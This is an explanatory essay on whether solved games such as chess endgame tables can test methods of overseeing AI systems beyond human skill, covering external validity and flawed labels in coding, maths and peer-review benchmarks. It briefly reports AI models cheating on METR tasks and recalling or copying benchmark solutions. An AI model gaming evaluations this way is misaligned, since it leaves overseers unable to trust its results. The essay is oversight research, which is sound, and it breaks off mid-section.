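# What solved games can show about overseeing open-ended tasks beyond human skill

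## Solved games as ground truth for tasks beyond human skill

In AI safety research, oversight means judging and correcting the work of an AI system. Developers already train language models largely through a form of oversight in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where it would fail. A very capable assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, and no person can reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Researchers study this problem under the name "scalable oversight", which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

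Oversight of tasks beyond human skill is hard to study by experiment, because testing a method means comparing the overseer's verdicts with the truth, and in the cases that matter most nobody knows the truth. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise (anyone can confirm that a photograph contains a bus). The dangerous ones are those on which human judgement errs systematically, because training that rewards whatever human judges approve of will preserve the errors they tend to miss.

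Most of the experiments that Bowkis and colleagues want therefore need a stand-in task with a known answer. They suggest using questions that a specialist can judge but a layperson cannot, and research problems that people solved after the AI system's training cutoff. Human experts supply the answers in both cases, so neither kind of task goes far beyond what the best experts can establish.

Solved games provide ground truth beyond human skill. In a game without chance or hidden information, such as chess or checkers, every position has a game-theoretic value, which is the result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly from there on. For some small games and some small parts of large ones, computers have worked out that value for every position, including positions that no human player could judge. Such a solution can serve as a value oracle, a source that returns the exact value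 of any position it covers with very little computation.

### Solving a game backwards

The usual way to build a value oracle is retrograde analysis, which starts from finished positions and works backward. A toy game illustrates the whole method. Two players share a pile of counters and take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

If the pile is empty, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. From a pile of one or two, the player to move can empty the pile at once, so both are won. From three, the only moves leave two or one, both won for the opponent, so three is lost. From four, taking one counter leaves the opponent with three, a lost position, so four is won. In general, a position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won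 for the opponent.

The same pass also gives each position's depth, which is the number of moves left in the game if the winner finishes as quickly as possible and the loser delays as long as possible. An empty pile has depth 0. The depth of a won position is one more than the smallest depth among the lost positions the player to move can leave the opponent. The depth of a lost position is one more than the largest depth among the positions it can lead to.

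| Counters in the pile | Value for the player to move | Depth | Correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lost | 0 | none |
| 1 | won | 1 | take one |
| 2 | won | 1 | take two |
| 3 | lost | 2 | none that saves the game |
| 4 | won | 3 | take one |
| 5 | won | 3 | take two |
| 6 | lost | 4 | none that saves the game |
| 7 | won | 5 | take one |

A reader will soon see from the second column that the multiples of three are lost positions, and can then play perfectly without the table. Larger games rarely have such a short rule for perfect play.

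The same procedure solves chess endings. An endgame table (or tablebase) holds the value of every position with a given small set of pieces, often along with its depth. To build one for king and queen against king, a program lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces, with either side to move, and marks those in which the lone king is checkmated, which correspond to the empty pile. It then marks the positions from which White can checkmate in one move, then those in which every Black move allows such a mate, and so on until a pass marks nothing new. Unlike the counter game, chess can go on forever or end in stalemate, so any position left unmarked is a draw.

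In a chess position with the white king on c5, the white queen on h7, the black king on c8 and White to move, White has no immediate mate. If the white king moves to c6, Black has two legal moves. The queen mates on b7 if the black king goes to b8, and on d7 if it goes to d8. Counted back from mate, the positions are lost at depth 0, won at 1, lost at 2 and won at 3, the same labels as for piles of zero, one, three and four counters. Chess players count only the winner's moves, so they would call the first position mate in two.

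A complete table also allows a very strict test. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports exact tables for king and rook against king, where the longest win takes sixteen moves, and for king and queen against king, where it takes ten. One attempt used a network for each ending, built from hand-derived heuristics. Exhaustive testing showed that the rook network could force mate against every defence from only 8.66 per cent of positions, and the queen network from 29.16 per cent. Against a single optimal defender, the rook network's figure was 61.79 per cent, so a grader that had only sampled games against one good opponent would have rated it much higher. A variant that read its moves from the table forced mate from all 175,168 rook positions and all 144,508 queen positions.

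Human players master both of those endings early on, so endings with more pieces are more relevant to oversight. Complete tables have covered all endings with up to seven pieces since 2018, and some of the wins in them take more than five hundred moves. Anyone can download or directly query Lichess' *Op1*, a partial table for eight pieces. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) remarks that the correct line in such endings is sometimes highly artificial, with counter-intuitive moves. It also lists nine men's morris, awari and checkers among the games that researchers have solved outright. For checkers, this means that researchers know the value of the starting position and a strategy that secures it, but not that they have a label for every position that weaker play might produce. A testbed needs labels for whatever positions it uses.

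### Superhuman play and perfect play

Chess programs have been stronger than any human for decades, but chess as a whole remains unsolved. A system can beat the best humans and still fall well short of perfect play, which never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured how far agents fell short of perfect play in Connect Four, which has an exact solver. They trained the agents by the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and compared the agents' moves with the solver's. All 60 games contained mistakes. The agents chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5 per cent of the time, but only 33 times out of 56 in positions reached by random play. Adding training on the solver's own choices raised the first figure to 84.9 per cent,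 still without a single perfect game. The solver's score favours quicker wins, so a move that keeps the win but delays it may count as a miss. Delayed wins cannot explain all the misses, though, because in the game that they plot move by move the score swings between won, drawn and lost.

Many chess experiments label positions with the evaluations of an engine such as Stockfish, but these are estimates and can be wrong. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) explicitly accepts engine evaluations as a robust heuristic and does not claim that they are the truth. A forum post, *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, looks for contradictions among a chess engine's evaluations, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. In one of its checks, quadrupling the amount of search roughly halved the rate of contradictions, so some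 evaluations were still wrong. Labels are free of this kind of error only if they come from endgame tables or from a game small enough to solve.

### Learning from easy tasks and from weak teachers

Two lines of research on language models already have the shape of the experiment that solved games invite. The first concerns easy-to-hard generalization, which is good performance on hard tasks by a model trained only on easy tasks with reliable labels. If it were dependable, people could supervise what they understand and trust the model with the rest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measure it on hard test questions by comparing a model trained on easy data, the same model trained on hard data, and the same model with no training on the task:

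(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Results on school science, college-level science, trivia and arithmetic questions were usually between 70 and 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means that training on easy data worked as well as training on hard data. Performance may begin to fall when the gap between training and test difficulty grows large enough.

Weak-to-strong generalization does not require reliable labels. It occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed labels outperforms the weaker model. Burns and colleagues used small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors and large ones as stand-ins for superhuman systems. They measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels was closed by training the strong model on the weak model's labels. With a GPT-2-level model supervising GPT-4, plain training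 typically closed about half of the gap on language tasks, and much less on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

Both measures have a denominator that can be computed only by training a model on correct labels for the hard tasks. This is feasible for college science and for the competition mathematics in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), which treats the lower three of five published difficulty levels as easy and the upper two as hard. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that nobody will have correct labels for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate.

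Most of this research on chess uses puzzles. Burns and colleagues took theirs from Lichess, which rates each puzzle by how often people of known strength solve it. They trained models on easy puzzles, with rating cutoffs from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than their training puzzles, often up to about 1500, but on the hardest they did no better than models without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. *Trust Functions* (2026) also uses puzzles, and scores a model's move as correct if it matches the puzzle's labelled best move. But ratings based on human attempts are of little use for problems that no human solves, which are the problems oversight research is about.

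### The proposal

Depth has no such ceiling, which is why an endgame table looks so useful. Suppose that expert players can reliably judge wins of up to twenty moves in some seven-piece ending. Experimenters could call those positions easy and sort the rest by depth, up to the longest win in the table. An overseer (a person, a person with an AI assistant, or a small model) practises on the easy positions, with labels that experts could have supplied. A much stronger system then proposes moves in the deeper positions, some of which keep the win and some of which don't, and the overseer accepts or rejects each one. The experimenters check these decisions against the table and plot the overseer's accuracy against depth, including depths that experts can't reliably judge. The same positions could test a model trained only on the easy set, and the troublesome term in the two measures above can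 be computed at any depth. All of this assumes that deeper positions are harder, which needs its own argument.

Parts of this idea appear in earlier work. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, propose giving a chess player a far stronger AI adviser that might be built to help or to mislead. (They call the adviser an oracle, but it is not a value oracle in the sense used here.) They want to learn how likely the adviser must be to be friendly before the player does better by listening to it. A threshold of 40 per cent would be worse news than one of 20 per cent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ELCK might require nontrivial scalable alignment progress*, proposes training an AI to explain top engines' moves as well as the best human analysts do, using human analysis only from players below some rating, and then lowering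 that rating step by step. The post favours chess partly because the game tree offers something a bit like ground truth to anyone who explores it. An endgame table provides actual ground truth for the positions it covers.

Exact labels are a major advantage of solved games. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that even people who have doctorates, or are studying for them, can be wrong as much as 40 per cent of the time on highly specialised physics questions. An experiment that uses such people's answers as labels cannot easily separate the overseer's mistakes from errors in the labels. The tables for solved games also hold far more positions than any study could use. Perhaps most valuable, the stronger party can actually be superhuman. Burns and colleagues worry that their own results overstate how well their method works, because large language models learn from text in which humans already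 display the skills the experiment then tries to draw out, and superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit. A system that learned an endgame by playing against itself relies little on human examples.

A seven-piece ending, however, is a precisely defined task even where no human can find the answer, while the work that most needs oversight is often not. An overseer in a research laboratory may have to decide how much an experiment reveals about a model that does not exist yet. A code reviewer has to decide whether a program serves a purpose that its user described in two sentences, and an official has to choose between policies whose effects will take years to appear. Such work is open-ended, with no fixed list of possible answers and no value oracle. If a method of oversight holds up in the endgame tables to a depth of two hundred moves, does that give anyone a reason to rely on it for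 research, code or policy, and how strong a reason?

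## What it takes for a finding from games to hold in other tasks

An argument from success in the endgame tables to research, code or policy work has five premises:

1. Solved positions have exact labels.
2. Experimenters can grade those positions by difficulty, including positions beyond human skill.
3. The grade captures whatever makes oversight fail.
4. The relation between the grade and the success of oversight is the same in open-ended tasks as in the game.
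5. Someone can place a given open-ended task on the same scale.

Endgame tables supply the labels and grade won and lost positions by depth. Drawn positions have no depth, so experimenters would have to grade them some other way. Even in a perfectly solved game, depth may not capture what makes oversight fail, because that depends on the overseers. In the counter game, a pile of 301 is a win at depth 201, but anyone who knows the rule about multiples of three plays it as easily as a pile of four.

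The last two premises concern the tasks people care about. Overseers might find long-range errors hard to catch in chess but easier to catch in software, where they can run the program and watch what it does. A proposal to reform a pension system has no count of moves left until the end, so even someone who trusted the accuracy curve from chess wouldn't know which point on it applied.

### Four conclusions

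How many of these premises have to be true depends on the conclusion. The most ambitious conclusion is that a figure measured in games also holds in other tasks. For example, if overseers catch 60 per cent of the errors at a certain depth in a game, they will also catch 60 per cent in code reviews of matching difficulty. This conclusion requires all five premises, and the fourth has to be literally true. If the curve for code reviews had the same shape but lay ten points lower, the 60 per cent prediction would be wrong.

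It takes less to conclude that a trend carries over, such as oversight getting worse as tasks get harder. The scale only has to put open-ended tasks in the right order, and the relation has to run in the same direction. But the direction can reverse. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives the example of supplementary teaching, which may increase the benefit of schooling where it helps pupils review their lessons and reduce it where classmates look down on those who need it. The direction could also reverse for errors whose effects continue for a long time. These are presumably harder to spot in chess, because the overseer has to look further ahead, but in software that people already use, many later effects give them more chances to notice the error.

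A third kind of conclusion is a ranking of methods. Suppose that overseers do better in the game when two AI systems argue opposite sides than when a single system advises them. If debate wins at every depth, we can prefer it for a policy question without knowing that question's depth, provided that moving from chess to policy doesn't favour the single adviser. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a guide for research on teaching, Campbell and Stanley (1963) remark that experiments can evaluate the relative efficacy of two therapies much more easily than the absolute effectiveness of either, because a placebo convincing enough to look like help may work as well as the therapy. Comparisons are therefore easier to make within an experiment, but the therapy that wins there may not win elsewhere. For example, a method that depends on explanations in words could lose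 in chess, where good moves often have none, and win in policy analysis.

Showing that a method is not generally reliable requires the fewest assumptions. A claim of general reliability covers all tasks of some broad kind, so one failure in a game refutes it, provided that the game is one of those tasks and the experimenters have exact labels. It doesn't matter whether depth measures difficulty or whether anyone can grade an open-ended task such as designing a pension reform.

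Even this conclusion rests on assumptions. The textbook chapter *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference* discusses the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's point that falsification depends on two assumptions nobody can fully test, that the claim is perfectly specified and that the measurements validly reflect the theory. The developers of a failed method could say that they meant it only for tasks in which an AI system can give reasons, or that the experiment tested a poor version of it, with overseers who barely knew how the pieces move. A few missed errors do not refute a claim of 95 per cent reliability, so the experiment has to estimate a failure rate.

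A method that fails in chess may still work well on code, but anyone who wants to use it there has to explain what code offers that chess lacks, and give some evidence that this makes the difference. If overseers can reliably judge chess positions far beyond their own playing strength, that would disprove the claim that overseeing work beyond one's own skill is impossible in principle.

### Construct validity and external validity

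The third premise raises a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named after. The fourth raises a problem of external validity, the degree to which a finding from one setting holds in another. *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference* illustrates construct validity with a study of whether patient education promotes recovery. Nurses in a Montreal hospital gave patients a tour and some basic facts about surgery before their operations. If the facts helped and the tour did not, "patient education" would be too broad a name for the cause.

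If overseers become less accurate as they have to look more moves ahead in a game, that doesn't by itself show that oversight fails on difficult tasks in general. The overseers may have lost track of where the pieces would stand after fifteen moves. A code reviewer can write things down and rerun the program, so this weakness might hardly affect code review.

External validity can fail even when the experimenter has named everything correctly. Campbell and Stanley explain that, strictly, an experiment demonstrates an effect only under the conditions in which it was run, including the barometric pressure and the participants' orientation in the magnetic field. Researchers generalize by guessing which of these conditions matter. They ignore magnetic fields when they study teaching, but not when they study iron bars. Conversely, weighing an iron bar before an experiment doesn't change the bar,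 but testing people beforehand has often changed how they respond later.

Such guesses rest on an assumption that Campbell and Stanley call the "stickiness" of nature: the closer two events are in time, space and measured properties, the more they tend to follow the same laws. On this assumption, results from a seven-piece ending are better evidence about eight-piece endings than about trade policy. But the assumption doesn't provide a way to measure the distance between tasks, so it can't settle whether chess is closer to mathematical proof than to debugging, or by how much. Campbell and Stanley think researchers learn how far a finding generalizes only piece by piece, by trying it elsewhere.

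### The extrapolator's circle

Overseers of open-ended work find it hard to test whether a finding from games holds in their own tasks. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Researchers study a model, such as a rat, because they can learn only a limited amount by studying the target, such as a human, directly. To justify applying a result to the target, they need to know that the model resembles it in the respects that matter. But if they knew the target well enough to be sure of that, they would have little need for the model.

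To check whether accuracy falls with difficulty in code review as it does in chess, a researcher would have to score overseers on programs of every difficulty and know whether each program was correct. With those labels, the researcher could test oversight on code directly, without using chess.

One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest where people know least about the target, because they also know least about how it differs from what was studied.

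Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing, which compares model and target at selected stages of the process that produces the effect. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that caused cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers couldn't ethically feed it to people to find out which animal was the better guide, so they compared how rats, mice and humans metabolize it. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Studies of cells also found that the poison bound to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better model, without following the whole process in a living person.

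The method saves the most work when there is a bottleneck, a late stage that any effect has to pass through. If the poison produces the same change at that stage in both species, differences at earlier stages have not prevented it, so researchers don't have to examine every earlier step.

For oversight, the process might be to read a proposed answer, find the point that determines whether it is right, check that point, and give a verdict. Researchers can study parts of this process in open-ended work by planting an error in a program or a policy memorandum and seeing whether reviewers look in the right place. They can do this without knowing the correct answer to everything else in the document. If overseers in chess usually failed because they never examined the decisive reply, and code reviewers usually failed because they never opened the file with the planted error, that would be some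 evidence of a shared mechanism. It would be weaker evidence about errors made by a superhuman system, which may not resemble the ones people think to plant.

Khosrowi doubts that comparative process tracing helps with prediction as much as it helps with explanation. When researchers took up the aflatoxin question, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed liver cancer. The researchers had to work out whether aflatoxin had contributed to the cases or whether hepatitis B, which was common in the same populations, explained them. Policy researchers, by contrast, usually want to predict the effect of something not yet tried in the target population.

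His example is a programme that gives out insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. It may work in one region and fail in another where people use the nets for fishing. Before anyone distributes nets in the second region, there are no statistics on how many people there would hang them properly. Distributing them would show whether the programme works there, but would also make the extrapolation unnecessary. Overseeing future AI systems poses the same kind of prediction problem, because a laboratory wants to know how a method will perform with a system it hasn't built yet.

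Khosrowi suggests partial checks. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, or ask residents what they would do with a net. Such evidence rarely yields a number, and people may misjudge or misreport their own behaviour, but it can rule out some important differences. In oversight, researchers could similarly ask experienced code reviewers how they would use an AI adviser's argument, and watch some of them do it.

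### A formula for carrying results over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out which assumptions would let a result carry over to another setting, and how to adjust the result when those assumptions hold. They complain that the literature consists mostly of "threats", explanations of what could go wrong, because citing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism.

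In their simplest example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where the population is older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

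Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. Writing do(x) means the researchers assign the treatment rather than just observe who takes it. P is the probability in the study population, P\* is the probability in the target population, and Σ_z is the sum over all age groups.

The same formula can be applied to oversight by letting x be the method, y the event that the overseer catches an error, and z the kind of error. Take an invented overseer who catches 95 per cent of errors with short consequences and 60 per cent of errors with long ones. In a set of game positions where 80 per cent of the errors have short consequences, the overseer catches

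0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88,

or 88 per cent. In a target task where only 20 per cent of the errors have short consequences, the figure is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67.

The overseer is exactly as good as before at each kind of error, but using the game result for the target task would overstate performance there by 21 points.

A different mix of errors can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose a second method catches 80 per cent of the errors with short consequences and 75 per cent of those with long ones. It would then catch 79 per cent of all errors in the game, nine points below the first method, and 76 per cent in the target task, nine points above it.

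Research, code and policy may also contain errors that no game contains, such as misreading what a user wanted. Suppose these make up half of the errors in the target task, while errors with short consequences make up 10 per cent and those with long consequences 40 per cent. If the overseer catches 95 per cent of the errors with short consequences and 60 per cent of those with long consequences, these two kinds contribute 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.335 to the share of all errors caught. The new kind adds between 0 and 0.5, so the overseer catches between 33.5 and 83.5 per cent of all errors.

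| Kind of error | Share caught | Share of errors in the game | Share in the target | Share in a target with a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short consequences | 95% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Long consequences | 60% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Kind absent from games | unknown | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **Overall share caught** | | **88%** | **67%** | **33.5% to 83.5%** |

The width of that range equals the new kind of error's share of the target. Testing a million more game positions would not narrow it, because only evidence about that kind of error can.

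To use the formula, researchers must measure the mix of errors in the target, which for oversight means sorting errors that the overseers may not have found. The formula also holds only if, among errors of the same kind, no other difference between game and target affects the chance of catching them. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables that meets this condition S-admissible. In their diagrams, an S marks every mechanism that may differ between the two populations, and leaving out an S means assuming that the mechanism is the same. If researchers have to put an S on every variable, they have no reason to believe that the populations share any mechanism, and they can't use the experiment to draw conclusions about the target. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that finds a suitable formula whenever the assumed diagram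 allows one.

Khosrowi objects that reweighting corrects for only one of three levels of difference between populations. It handles different proportions of z, but not a z that has a stronger or weaker influence in the target, or a causal structure that differs altogether. In his simple linear model, the effect of a treatment is β + γW, where W is a characteristic such as teacher quality and γ is the amount by which each unit of W changes the effect. Adjusting for a different W gives the right answer only if γ is the same in both places. In the invented example, long consequences reduce the share of errors the overseer catches by 35 percentage points. If they reduced it by 70 points in the target, the overseer would catch only 25 per cent of errors with long consequences there, and the overall result for the 20/80 mix would be 39 per cent instead of 67.

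Findings are also harder to transfer when the recorded variable is only a proxy. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers in Los Angeles recorded language proficiency instead of age, and that proficiency itself has no effect on the outcome. The researchers should make no adjustment if New Yorkers differ in proficiency only because they learn languages younger, but may need one if New Yorkers are older. They cannot tell from the recorded data which is the case. Depth may also be a proxy. In a particular ending, it might correlate with whatever makes overseers fail, such as the number of tempting wrong moves, but that correlation might be different in another game or absent in code.

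The formula also assumes that the treatment doesn't change z. An oversight method could easily change it, because an AI system that learns which errors its overseers catch may start making other kinds. The correct weights are then the proportions of each kind of error in the target under that method, which researchers cannot determine from errors made before the method was in use.

Games differ from open-ended tasks in the size of the state space, in having an opponent, and in having correct moves that often come without reasons. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, each difference is a threat to applying a finding from games to other tasks. It blocks the inference only if it changes how often overseers catch errors of a given kind and researchers cannot measure and adjust for that change.

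### Chess as the fruit fly of artificial intelligence

Biologists rely on model organisms despite all these difficulties, and AI researchers have long claimed chess as theirs. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, credits the saying that chess is the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence to Alexander Kronrod, who may have used it around 1966 to placate physicists who complained that a chess match was taking up their computer time. McCarthy imagines someone telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 to study elephants because they are far more useful than fruit flies. Morgan could have answered that flies breed a new generation within two weeks, that thousands fit in a bottle and that they cost little to feed. Endgame positions have a similar advantage for research, since they cost even less than flies.

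McCarthy also thought that computer chess had failed in this role. He complained that the people who worked on it were mostly "sportsmen and businessmen" who had little interest in publishing how their programs worked so that others could build on them. In effect, they had improved their programs' play and neglected the science. Oversight research could make the same mistake. Overseers who practise on endgame tables will get better at endgames, but a team could spend years raising the overseers' scores without finding out why they accept bad advice.

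McCarthy hoped instead for an account of how people reason with plans that skip over individual moves. In one of his examples, a chess position from a 1974 dissertation, White's king can walk around a chain of pawns and win one of them within ten moves. The chess programs of 1989 solved it in three to twenty seconds by searching through moves. A person sees the route and checks that Black's king cannot leave a certain area to stop it. If White's king started further away, the plan would take fourteen moves, but McCarthy judged that it would be no harder for a human player. An account of this reasoning could be useful outside chess even if no success rate carried over.

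*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* includes reasoning from shared ancestry as one strategy for applying animal results to humans. Fruit flies and people inherited much of their cellular machinery from common ancestors. Chess and policy analysis have no comparable common origin, but the same person or language model can oversee both. An overseer that defers to confident advice in chess may well do the same when reviewing code. A weakness that comes from the task itself, such as having to picture a board many moves ahead, is less likely to carry over.

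The same work also lists reasoning from robustness, which in oversight research would mean looking for a result that holds in many different settings. Campbell and Stanley praise one such experiment, in which short written comments on pupils' examinations improved their later results. The effect appeared across 74 teachers in 12 school systems, with almost no sign that it depended on the teacher or the subject. Miller and colleagues similarly propose repeating their chess adviser experiments across many types of games, including ones with chance, hidden information or more than two players. If the best way to treat an untrustworthy adviser were the same in all of them, they argue, there would be reason to suspect that it also applies to a powerful general AI system.

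That would be better evidence than chess alone could give, and a method that failed in half the games would be easy to rule out as a general solution. But a hundred games might all lack the misunderstood instructions and disputed goals of open-ended work, whereas the 74 teachers worked in the kind of classroom the researchers wanted to generalize to. Miller and colleagues themselves worry that developers who learn to outsmart a chess adviser could come to believe they can safely handle a far more powerful system.

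## What code, research and policy tasks have instead of a value oracle

Nobody can look up the value of a program or a pension reform, so researchers who want to score the overseers of such work need some other record of what was right. They can use automated tests for code, answer keys and the judgement of other scientists for research, and what happened after a policy took effect. These substitutes for a value oracle can fail in four ways.

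The label that these tasks have instead of a value oracle can be wrong. It can also be partial, covering only some of what makes an answer good, or late, arriving after someone has had to act. Or it can be undefined, because people disagree about what the answer should achieve. More careful checking can correct a wrong label, and waiting may be enough for a late one, but neither helps in that last case.

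### Code

Code comes closest to having an oracle, because anyone can run a program and see what it does. An automated test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models), consists of 500 problems that developers once solved in open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, but not the tests, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test, including those that failed on the old code and those that already passed.

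The people who wrote these tests had already solved the problem in their own way, and some of the tests reject any other solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4 per cent of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or description. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that the description didn't ask for. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical routine, but the tests checked repairs to three faults.

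These percentages apply to tasks that were hard for a strong model, and a flawed test is one reason a model may fail. If all the tasks outside the audit were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated the share at 5 to 10 per cent.

Models may also pass by recalling the answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could recite the original repair or details of the description for some tasks, presumably because they were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In a related case, its reasoning included a parameter that the description didn't require but that appeared in the project's later release notes. Passing such tasks is poor evidence that a model can repair unfamiliar programs.

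OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents (models that use tools to work through many steps on their own), supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4 per cent of all public tasks. Human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken task that the filter didn't flag.

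Some of the broken tasks reject good patches, and others let incomplete ones through. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Even if only 27.4 per cent of the tasks are broken, the lower count, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7 per cent of the benchmark (80.3 + 27.4 − 100). It may have met lax tests, guessed an unstated detail or found the solution somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

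Even flawless tests would be only a partial check, since a program can behave correctly and still be hard for other people to maintain. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one still got the core function wrong. METR roughly estimated that fixing such a patch would take a person 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a whole task.

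For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem.

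The maintainers were not an oracle either. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34 per cent counts as 50. The models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests after this correction, and about 35 points lower before it. The correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. METR notes that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

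METR does not conclude that the models couldn't produce mergeable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, and the newest model dates from late 2025. But an experimenter who used the tests as labels would have marked a reviewer wrong for rejecting many patches that the maintainers also rejected.

### Research

Even in mathematics, where problems can have definite answers, labels can be wrong. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. Expert mathematicians write and review the problems, and a program can check each submitted answer against a key. When Epoch AI had experts review a random sample a second time, they found errors in about one problem in twenty. In a later analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of the problems and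 assumed an error rate of 10 per cent to be cautious.

The true error rate was much higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were right. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the full review a month later led Epoch to correct 135 problems and remove 12, together 42 per cent of the original set, leaving 338. Grading an overseer against the old answer key would sometimes have penalised it for rejecting a false answer. Proofs that a computer can check avoid this, though Epoch AI points out that someone still has to formalise the problem statement correctly.

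A correct answer key doesn't settle what counts as solving a task. METR also estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one scores the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust. Whether a successful cheat should count depends on what the measurement is for. Someone who wants to know what the model could do if it tried may care about the skill involved in cheating, while someone who wants to hand work over to it has no use for a result obtained that way. Chess endings don't raise this question, because a legal move either keeps the win or doesn't, however the player found it.

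Unlike FrontierMath problems, most research has no known answers to check against. The usual substitute is peer review, in which other scientists decide whether a paper deserves publication. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

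Kirgis and colleagues wanted better-informed judges. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments, but it could not look up the original findings. The researchers behind each submission, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed what the agent had written.

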